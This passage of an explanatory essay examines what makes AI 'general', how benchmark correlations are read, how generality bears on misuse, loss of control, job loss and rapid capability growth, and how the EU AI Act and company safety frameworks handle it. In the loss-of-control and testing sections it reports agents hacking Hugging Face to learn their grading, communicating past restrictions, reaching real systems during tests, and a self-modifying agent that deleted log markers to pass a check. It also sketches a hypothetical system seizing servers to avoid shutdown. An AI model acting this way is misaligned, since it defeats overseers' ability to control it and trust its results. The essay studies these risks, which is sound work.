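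The threshold view has one important strength. If generality works like place-value notation, a system's test scores might rise steadily without the system ever becoming general, and the scores would not show whether it had. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch compared expecting to build an AGI without first understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

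However, testing alone could not confirm that a system had crossed the threshold. A clerk who writes down every number we ask for may know the rule or may have a very long list. Deutsch would reply that we need a theory of how explaining works, which we could then check against the machine's design. Without such a theory, the view leaves disputed cases undecided. If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, a defender of the threshold could still say that finding a proof isn't the same as creating an explanation.

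Even if there is such a threshold, two universal explainers could differ enormously in how much they explain in a lifetime, just as a pocket calculator and a supercomputer can both use place-value notation but differ enormously in speed. For most purposes we would still want to know how much a system can do and how quickly. Deutsch's claim is therefore compatible with measuring ability, but it implies that these measurements don't capture the most important difference between minds.

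### Hanson's collection of tools

The economist Robin Hanson has long held nearly the opposite view, that a capable mind is a large collection of tools, none of which provides most of its power. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in their 2008 debate about whether a single AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. In a 2014 blog post, Hanson defined "intelligence" as average ability across many mental tasks. On this view we should not expect a threshold, because each new tool makes some tasks possible or easier, and generality grows with the collection.

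Human history gives this view some support. People now do far more kinds of work than they did ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have accumulated writing, algebra, double-entry bookkeeping and many other methods. But somebody had to invent these tools, and anyone who learns them has to recognize when to use each one. Deutsch would say that this ability makes people universal and that the tools are its products. Hanson's collection would need something similar, or it would have the same trouble with mixed tasks as the switchboard of specialists.

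The two views are closer than they seem, because tools differ in how widely they apply. Place-value notation, for example, is a single tool that lets people write any whole number. Someone who agrees with Hanson can accept that a few tools apply this widely and still expect most progress to come from many small additions. It would help to know whether a mind's abilities come mostly from a common source or from separate ones. Researchers have looked for a common source by checking whether systems good at one thing are usually good at others.

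### Whether abilities rise together in AI models

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krakauer found that a common factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks, and that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

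A common factor can have an ordinary cause. Suppose a school tests all its pupils, aged 6 to 16, on reading, running and arithmetic. The older pupils will do better at all three, so a single factor, age, will account for most of the variation. The common factor would be much weaker among the ten-year-olds alone.

For AI models, release date and size may have the same effect as age. When Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in another large set of results seemed to reflect model size and disappeared from a statistical model that treated size separately.

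Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but after they controlled for other influences, gains on one benchmark could accompany losses on another. They warn that many of the entries are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 people would.

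Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the common factor weakened over time. It accounted for 92% of the variation on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained ever larger models, then began to specialize in reasoning, writing code and using tools. This is plausible, but each period has only seven models, too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Krakauer also saw signs of a second factor in later models, but a statistical check did not confirm it.

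Another of Krakauer's arguments is weaker. After removing the common factor, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and took this as a sign that improving one ability weakens another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. Pure noise would then produce an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern of individual pairs may be. For instance, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, as did those in school arithmetic and writing code.

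### Correlations in animals

Comparative psychologists have found common factors in other species too. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed this work in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They judged that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still needed to show that the factor represents such an ability. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments that gave mice five tests of different kinds of learning. Mice that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and one factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation. Most birds tested gave similar results, but explaining the results for song sparrows required two factors.

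Critics of Burkart and colleagues objected to inferring a mental ability from the statistics. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of the mind. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, cautions that if every test in a set depends on learning associations, animals that are good at this will do well on all of them, even if they have no broader ability.

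One remedy is to check whether the factor predicts anything outside the tests that produced it. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treated the common factor it found in dogs as purely statistical until it had made such checks. It first tested whether the factor was related to how much dogs explore and how they react to new things, since studies of various species have linked these traits to faster learning.

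### What a common factor would show

If one common factor accounts for most of the differences among language models, a model's scores on a few tests predict its scores on others well, and a single ranking loses little information. Such a factor is the best evidence for the graded view, but the evidence applies only to systems like those in the sample, so it can't be used to place a person or a chess engine in the same ranking.

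It also doesn't show that the abilities have a common source. As Krakauer notes, theorists since Godfrey Thomson in 1916 have explained the correlations solely by overlap in the abilities that tests draw on. Suppose a mind has ten small, unrelated abilities. One test draws equally on the first six and another draws equally on the last six, so they share two. Their scores will correlate at 2/6, or about 0.33, although neither test measures general intelligence. A mind made of many tools, as Hanson describes, would therefore produce a common factor if different tasks used some of the same tools. A population of Deutsch's universal explainers could produce one too, if some thought faster than others.

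The strength of the factor also doesn't measure how general the members of a population are. The factor accounts for about 40% of the variation among people and about the same among mice, yet people can do far more kinds of thing. If its strength measured generality, language models, for which the figure is 90%, would be more than twice as general as humans. Hernández-Orallo describes a similar oddity in Spearman's own data, where the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group but only 0.47 in a normal-ability group, though later researchers have disputed whether this pattern is real. The statistic reflects how individuals differ, so an ability they all have to the same extent cannot contribute to it, however important.

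### Unclear borders

The cases of Molaison and of Laplane's patients support the cluster view, because each person lost one feature without their intelligence becoming narrow. If someone lost the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as well as the ability to learn, we would be much less sure that their intelligence was still general. If their range of skills then shrank to playing chess, they would be close to the chess engine. No single loss in this series obviously turns a general intelligence into a narrow one.

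A defender of the threshold view can reply that our uncertainty about the border doesn't prove there isn't one. Before anyone understood atoms, people could not always tell gold from similar metals, but the difference was real. The reply is fair, and a good theory of explanation might one day reveal such a border. So far, nobody has found a mechanism that every general intelligence has and every narrow system lacks.

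Until someone does, the profile view describes actual systems most accurately, because it keeps the information that a total discards. It still allows some rankings. If one system is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, as GPT-5 was compared with GPT-4, it is more general on any sensible rule. When each is better at something, the ranking depends on which abilities matter for the purpose at hand. Two people could then know everything about a model's abilities and still disagree about whether to call it general.

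## Which criterion matters most for risk

People who disagree about whether a model is general may still agree that it is dangerous, because each kind of harm requires only some abilities. Someone who wants to break into a bank's computers needs a model that is good at hacking, whether or not it can also write poetry. An employer who wants to replace a whole office needs a model with a much wider range of abilities.

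### Misuse

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. A narrow system can be enough if it is very good at one dangerous task. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe their company's program for designing new medicines, which normally penalized toxic molecules. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

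To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, someone still has to get the ingredients, make the chemical without being poisoned, and release it. The AI system's breadth matters more when the attacker knows less. A team of chemists might need help only with the design, but an amateur would need help with every step, which takes a broader system.

Hacking needs fewer physical steps, so skill in hacking alone can do more harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software before others had similar models. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

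Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

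The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

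Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, but its hacking skill could still have come from special training. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Epoch AI's review does not address this question, and outsiders can't settle it without the training data. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because much of hacking is reading code closely and working out how it will respond to strange input. But if the explanation is right, this is near transfer, from programming to something very similar, and is weak evidence of an ability that extends to unrelated fields. It would also mean that developers who train a model to program very well can't prevent it from becoming skilled at hacking just by leaving hacking out of the training.

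The best objection is that defenders can use the same skill first. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models like Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year of security testing in under three weeks. This makes a disaster less likely if defenders can repair flaws quickly enough, but it does not show that an attacker needs a general system.

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* calls the question of whether Mythos is AGI "a red herring", because AI can do harm without being AGI. The order in which a model gains skills may matter more. Morris and colleagues warn that a model could become good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. A test of average ability would not reveal this danger.

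### Carlsmith's three conditions

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focused on systems that meet three conditions. The first, advanced capability, is outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. The second, agentic planning, is making and carrying out plans toward objectives based on a model of the world. The third, strategic awareness, requires this model to represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

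Suppose a company tells a system to keep a website running whatever happens. With strategic awareness, the system can predict that the staff might shut it down, and that taking control of the servers would prevent this. Agentic planning lets it plan the steps for taking control, and advanced capability makes those steps likely to succeed. Power helps with almost any goal, including an assigned one, so the system can have a reason to seek power without setting its own goals or valuing power for its own sake.

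Carlsmith's conditions do not include generality, and a system could meet the first one by excelling at a single kind of task. But strategic awareness requires some breadth. To predict what would happen after it seized the servers, the system would need to know about passwords, electricity bills, managers and the police. A chess engine plans ahead and beats every human at chess, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the chessboard. The breadth required is mainly breadth of knowledge, since a system could understand how people would react to a takeover and still be bad at most of their jobs.

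Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk first published by MIRI, give generality a larger role. They expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, which they think would very likely be goal-oriented and pursue the wrong goals. Part of their evidence is that computers have usually far surpassed people soon after matching them. Go programs, for example, went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year.

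Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself millions of times, but it can't practice taking over a country that way. The argument that a system could become dangerous before it reaches human-level generality is stronger for fields where a computer can check success, such as mathematics and parts of hacking, because a system might surpass people in those fields first.

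### Evidence from agents that broke out

Several incidents in 2026 help show which properties are enough for a small loss of control. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

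The agents that hacked Hugging Face needed operational autonomy and skill at hacking. They did not need goal autonomy, since they broke into the company's systems to do well on a test that people had given them. They also did not need to be able to do most human jobs.

Incidents at Anthropic are weaker evidence that models will defy people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believed what it was told could have attacked a real company while trying to follow its instructions.

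Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such incidents are mainly security failures. They say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They add that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They also reject the assumption that an agent outside people's control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

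This is a good account of what went wrong, but it does not show that the same methods will work on more capable agents. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that controlling agents is not a solved problem. They also say they underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how quickly models could improve at hacking. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning they would run without the company's permission. Starting one is much easier than keeping it running once people try to shut it down.

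### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls systems with high levels of all three "highly risky" and says that nobody should build them until people can guarantee that they are secure. Autonomy here means acting independently, generality means broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at mental tasks. If he is right, removing any one of these properties should make a system much safer.

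In 1988 a graduate student released a program with no generality, which copied itself across the early internet so many times that it made thousands of computers unusable. It had a simple kind of operational autonomy, and its creator couldn't call it back. But it couldn't adapt when administrators worked out how it spread, and they removed most of it within days. A system skilled only at hacking would be much harder to stop, but people could still use countermeasures outside its field, such as unplugging computers, that it would not be able to resist. A lack of generality therefore limits how long a system can hold out against people, but not how much damage it can do before they stop it.

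Removing autonomy, as the Scientist AI and bounded AI services try to do in different ways, makes a system less likely to carry out a harmful plan without anyone's approval. It doesn't prevent misuse, since a criminal can follow a tool's advice. It is also easy to reverse, because anyone who has a capable enough model can write a short program that turns it into an agent. Turning a narrow model into a general one is much harder, so a limit on a system's generality is likely to last longer than a limit on its autonomy once other people have their own copies.

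A system without much intelligence could attempt many kinds of task but would do most of them badly. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, sees something like this in today's agents, which are capable of a great deal but much less reliable. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. A takeover would probably need many steps to succeed, and a failed step could alert people. But unreliable agents are also less useful, so companies are trying to close the gap.

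Removing autonomy, generality or high intelligence from a system therefore reduces the risk of losing control of it, though low intelligence may protect only briefly. The combination of all three is a reasonable guide to where that risk is greatest, but a poor guide to misuse, because people can misuse a system that lacks autonomy or generality.

### Job loss and concentration of power

A narrow machine can eliminate an occupation, as automatic exchanges largely did with telephone operators, but the people who lose those jobs can look for other kinds of work. A broad system might be able to do that other work too, and one that learned quickly could take over new jobs soon after employers created them. Breadth therefore largely determines whether job losses spread across the economy, while continued learning affects whether displaced workers can move into new occupations.

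A system also has to be reliable, because many jobs consist of long chains of steps. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An employer who has to check every step for errors may save very little.

Morris and colleagues suggest that society may change rapidly once AI reaches their Competent level, at which a system does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. But they define levels by what a system can do, not by how people use it, because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of the workplace. AI could therefore have broad ability for some time without causing much unemployment.

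Job loss could also come before AI has broad abilities. Skorburg worries about employers redesigning human work to suit AI. Waymo first opened its cars to the public in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new, the streets form a grid and the weather is predictably sunny. An office could likewise restrict what customers may ask for until an unreliable system can handle most requests. The system would then need less breadth and reliability, though customers might get worse service.

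Breadth and reliability also matter for concentration of power. A government or company normally depends on many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or leave. AI that could do most of their work would make its owner less dependent on them. A lack of goal autonomy does not protect against this, because a would-be dictator would prefer a system that pursues whatever goal it is given to one that might choose a different one.

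Narrow systems already help governments control people, for example by recognizing faces or finding forbidden posts. These governments still need police officers to make arrests and officials to run prisons. Narrow systems can increase a ruler's power, but ending the ruler's dependence on other people would take much broader AI and probably robots as well.

### Rapid growth in capability

If AI systems become good at AI research, they can help build better systems, which can then do research faster. This process could begin with a narrow system, because it requires skill at AI research, not at law or plumbing. Patel, for example, forecasts that narrow AI systems doing research will find the missing method for learning on the job.

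The research can speed up a great deal before AI does all of it. Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, the rest continues at the old speed, and the parts happen one after another. The overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
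| 100% | 10 times |

In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

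Later models came closer to Anthropic's early warning threshold. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed that threshold.

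The size of the speedup is still uncertain. METR's estimate, reported by Mowshowitz, ranges from a modest 1.3 times to a very large 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. We can't infer the speedup from that figure, because leading a task could mean anything from choosing the question to running a routine test.

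AI is probably speeding up research, but research may not keep getting faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 50% faster. If each generation also takes 20% more work than the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, they take 16 and 21 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect.

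Growth that continued indefinitely would also need open-endedness, and researchers in that field have worried about safety for years. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People want an open-ended system because it finds things they did not expect, but that also makes its behavior hard to predict. Tighter restrictions may prevent useful discoveries as well as harmful ones.

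Zhang and colleagues saw a small example with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They asked it to fix a fault in which agents falsely reported using their tools. Their test looked for markers in the agent's log. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the fault from the test without fixing it. The researchers caught this because they had kept a record of every change. A system that also invented its own tests would be harder to check, since there might be no independent standard to judge it by.

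Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended only if an observer keeps learning from what it produces. If human experts can no longer learn from its products, the system has stopped being open-ended for people, even if other AI systems can still learn from it. That would be a possible warning sign and a reason to pause the system, though not proof that it was dangerous.

### Failure of advance testing

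Companies test models before release and use the results to decide which safeguards to add. This works best if the system will only face situations like those in the tests. Transfer makes the tests less informative, because the system may do well at tasks that nobody tested. A system that keeps learning may also have skills six months later that the tested version lacked. Even if a system's weights are frozen, it can gain abilities through saved notes or a better harness.

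Evaluators already struggle to find the limits of models that don't keep learning. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Better tests can help, but evaluators have to develop them before the model outgrows them. Epoch AI found that scores on several hacking benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid much of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5.

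Testers may also miss what happened during their own tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of its four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, in records the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan and found no other incidents as serious. A system that works for months across many companies would leave far more records to check.

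Testing how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. Models may do well on tests of good behavior because training taught them to pass those tests. ARC-AGI scores raise the same doubt when models have trained on similar puzzles.

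Transfer can also make a system safer if good behavior carries over to untested situations. For example, a model that understood why it should not deceive customers might also refuse to deceive a government inspector. But skills and good behavior may not transfer equally far, so testers would have to check both in situations that the developer had not used in training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere but has gone unnoticed. (Misalignment means that a model's aims differ from those its developers intended.) But the report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

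In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

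In Carlsmith's terms, METR's reassurance depends mostly on the models lacking sufficiently advanced capability. It therefore applies to the July models and weakens as models improve. A model that got much better at hacking or at hiding what it was doing could become more dangerous without becoming broader.

### Comparing the harms

The table shows which properties each kind of harm depends on. Several of the most important ones, such as reliability and skill in a particular field, are not among the five criteria for generality.

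| Harm | What matters most | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | high skill in one dangerous field | breadth, if the attacker is unskilled; operational autonomy, if there are many targets |
| Loss of control | goal pursuit, strategic awareness, and skill at something that gives power | breadth and transfer, which help a system resist new countermeasures |
| Job loss | breadth and reliability | continued learning and operational autonomy |
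| Concentration of power | breadth, reliability and obedience | operational autonomy |
| Rapid growth in capability | skill at AI research | operational autonomy; open-endedness, if growth is to continue |
| Failure of advance testing | transfer and continued learning | breadth and open-endedness, which leave more to test |

None of these harms requires goal autonomy, although a system that set its own goals could make loss of control more likely and testing harder. Rules that applied only to AI with its own goals would therefore miss many of these harms.

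The main disagreement is about how much generality a system would need to take control from people. Carlsmith's conditions allow for a system with broad knowledge but only a few outstanding skills, while Bensinger and colleagues focus on AI that can do anything a human can. The answer affects how much warning people would get. If a takeover requires human-level generality, AI may visibly improve at ordinary work for years beforehand, but if a few skills are enough, the danger could arrive while models still fail at many office jobs.

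People also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money is more likely to help if it is spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They say many safety researchers see the recent incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment, and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Which approach is better depends largely on whether control methods, which are partly software, can keep working on systems that are better than their overseers at finding software flaws.

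## How laws and company safety rules use these criteria

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for AI models with broad abilities. Its definition of a "general-purpose AI model", reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers of such models must document them for businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

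The definition doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range or what makes two tasks distinct. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, decided it could not list the tasks precisely and looked for a criterion that was easier to check.

### Computing power as a stand-in for breadth

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

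A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, would need 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^23. The Commission chose 10^23 as its threshold because the Act's preamble treats models with about a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

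The Commission added the output test because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which usually gives them a wider range of abilities than other models. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and may use benchmarks later.

A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech would pass both tests, because it uses ten times the required computing and generates text. The Commission would still exclude it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A chess model trained with the same computing would fail the output test. The guidelines also allow a model below the computing threshold to count if it turns out to be general. Computing and output type are only evidence of how much a model can do, which is the legal question.

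The guidelines' examples illustrate the problem of counting tasks. The Commission thinks that making pictures from text can involve a wide range of distinct tasks, since the pictures can be of almost anything. But it classes making songs from text and lyrics as a narrow set of tasks, although a song can be a lullaby, an anthem or an advertisement. The guidelines don't explain this difference.

### The factors for systemic risk

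The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking. Under *Article 51*, one of the two ways a model can enter this class is by having "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can dispute the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards.

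The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The factors it considers, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with the model's size, data and computing. The table matches all the factors to the criteria for generality.

| Factor | Closest criterion |
|---|---|
| number of tasks done without additional training | breadth |
| adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks | transfer and continued learning |
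| level of autonomy | operational autonomy |
| access to tools | none, though tools let an autonomous system do more |
| types of input and output | a rough sign of breadth |
| number of weights, training data and computing | none, since these are what went into the model |
| scalability and number of users | none, since these concern the model's reach |

The Act doesn't specify whether new learning has to last, so learning a task from the context might be enough. It also doesn't define "autonomy". The most natural reading is operational autonomy, because the factor appears beside scalability and tools, and nothing in the list mentions a system choosing its own goals. The list doesn't include open-endedness either.

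Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of these factors, so a model doesn't have to score highly on all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in 2025 that the Act could take more account of the distinctive properties of AI agents. Annex XIII gives the European Commission some room to do this, and the Commission has since said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

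The Act also partly covers learning after release. The Commission counts any further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout that lifecycle, including after retraining.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to delay and simplify other rules. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the definition of a general-purpose model, Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged, but the definition now also affects who enforces the Act. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on that system, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

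### Thresholds in company rules

The largest AI companies' own safety rules set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, regardless of whether a model is general, and specify what the company should do when a model reaches one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy has changed a great deal since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on risk reports and external review.

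OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. The three main categories are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI (May 2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research.

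All three companies have thresholds for AI research, but the thresholds measure different things. The table gives the wording from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026), OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025).

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| OpenAI, High | equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
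| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" needed in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns helping researchers, long before Google DeepMind's automation threshold, which concerns replacing them. None of the thresholds requires skill outside AI research, so a narrow system could reach any of them. This is appropriate because the risk doesn't depend on broader skills.

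Anthropic clarified its threshold in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose half the time needed for progress is researchers' work and half is waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the speed of the researchers' work but not of the experiments, progress is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2), or 1.33, times as fast. The model would then reach the threshold if it meant researchers' productivity, but fall well short if it meant the rate of progress.

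Even when a threshold is clearly worded, a company may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. METR's estimate of the speedup in AI research, for example, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be below or above a doubling. Companies can act before they have proof. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not have to decide whether the model was an AGI to reach this conclusion.

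### AGI in OpenAI's Charter and its deal with Microsoft

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The Charter's definition of AGI requires "highly autonomous systems", so a system that could advise on every job but carry out none would not qualify.

The term "AGI" once mattered much more in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor. Microsoft's license covered only technology developed before OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A narrow program that traded shares extremely well could meet that definition, while a far more general system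 might not if its owner gave it away.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel verified one, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end, but Microsoft would still keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that the payments run through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. The main financial terms therefore no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI.

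Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can settle rights that depend on AGI until someone defines the term. The paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. Under the original agreement, OpenAI's board would have certified a result from which OpenAI stood to gain. The panel would have made the certification more independent, but its members would still have needed a definition. Fixed dates avoid the need for one, which is sensible in a contract about money. They would be a poor substitute in a safety rule, because a model's dangers don't depend on the date.

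### A cheap filter or a specific test

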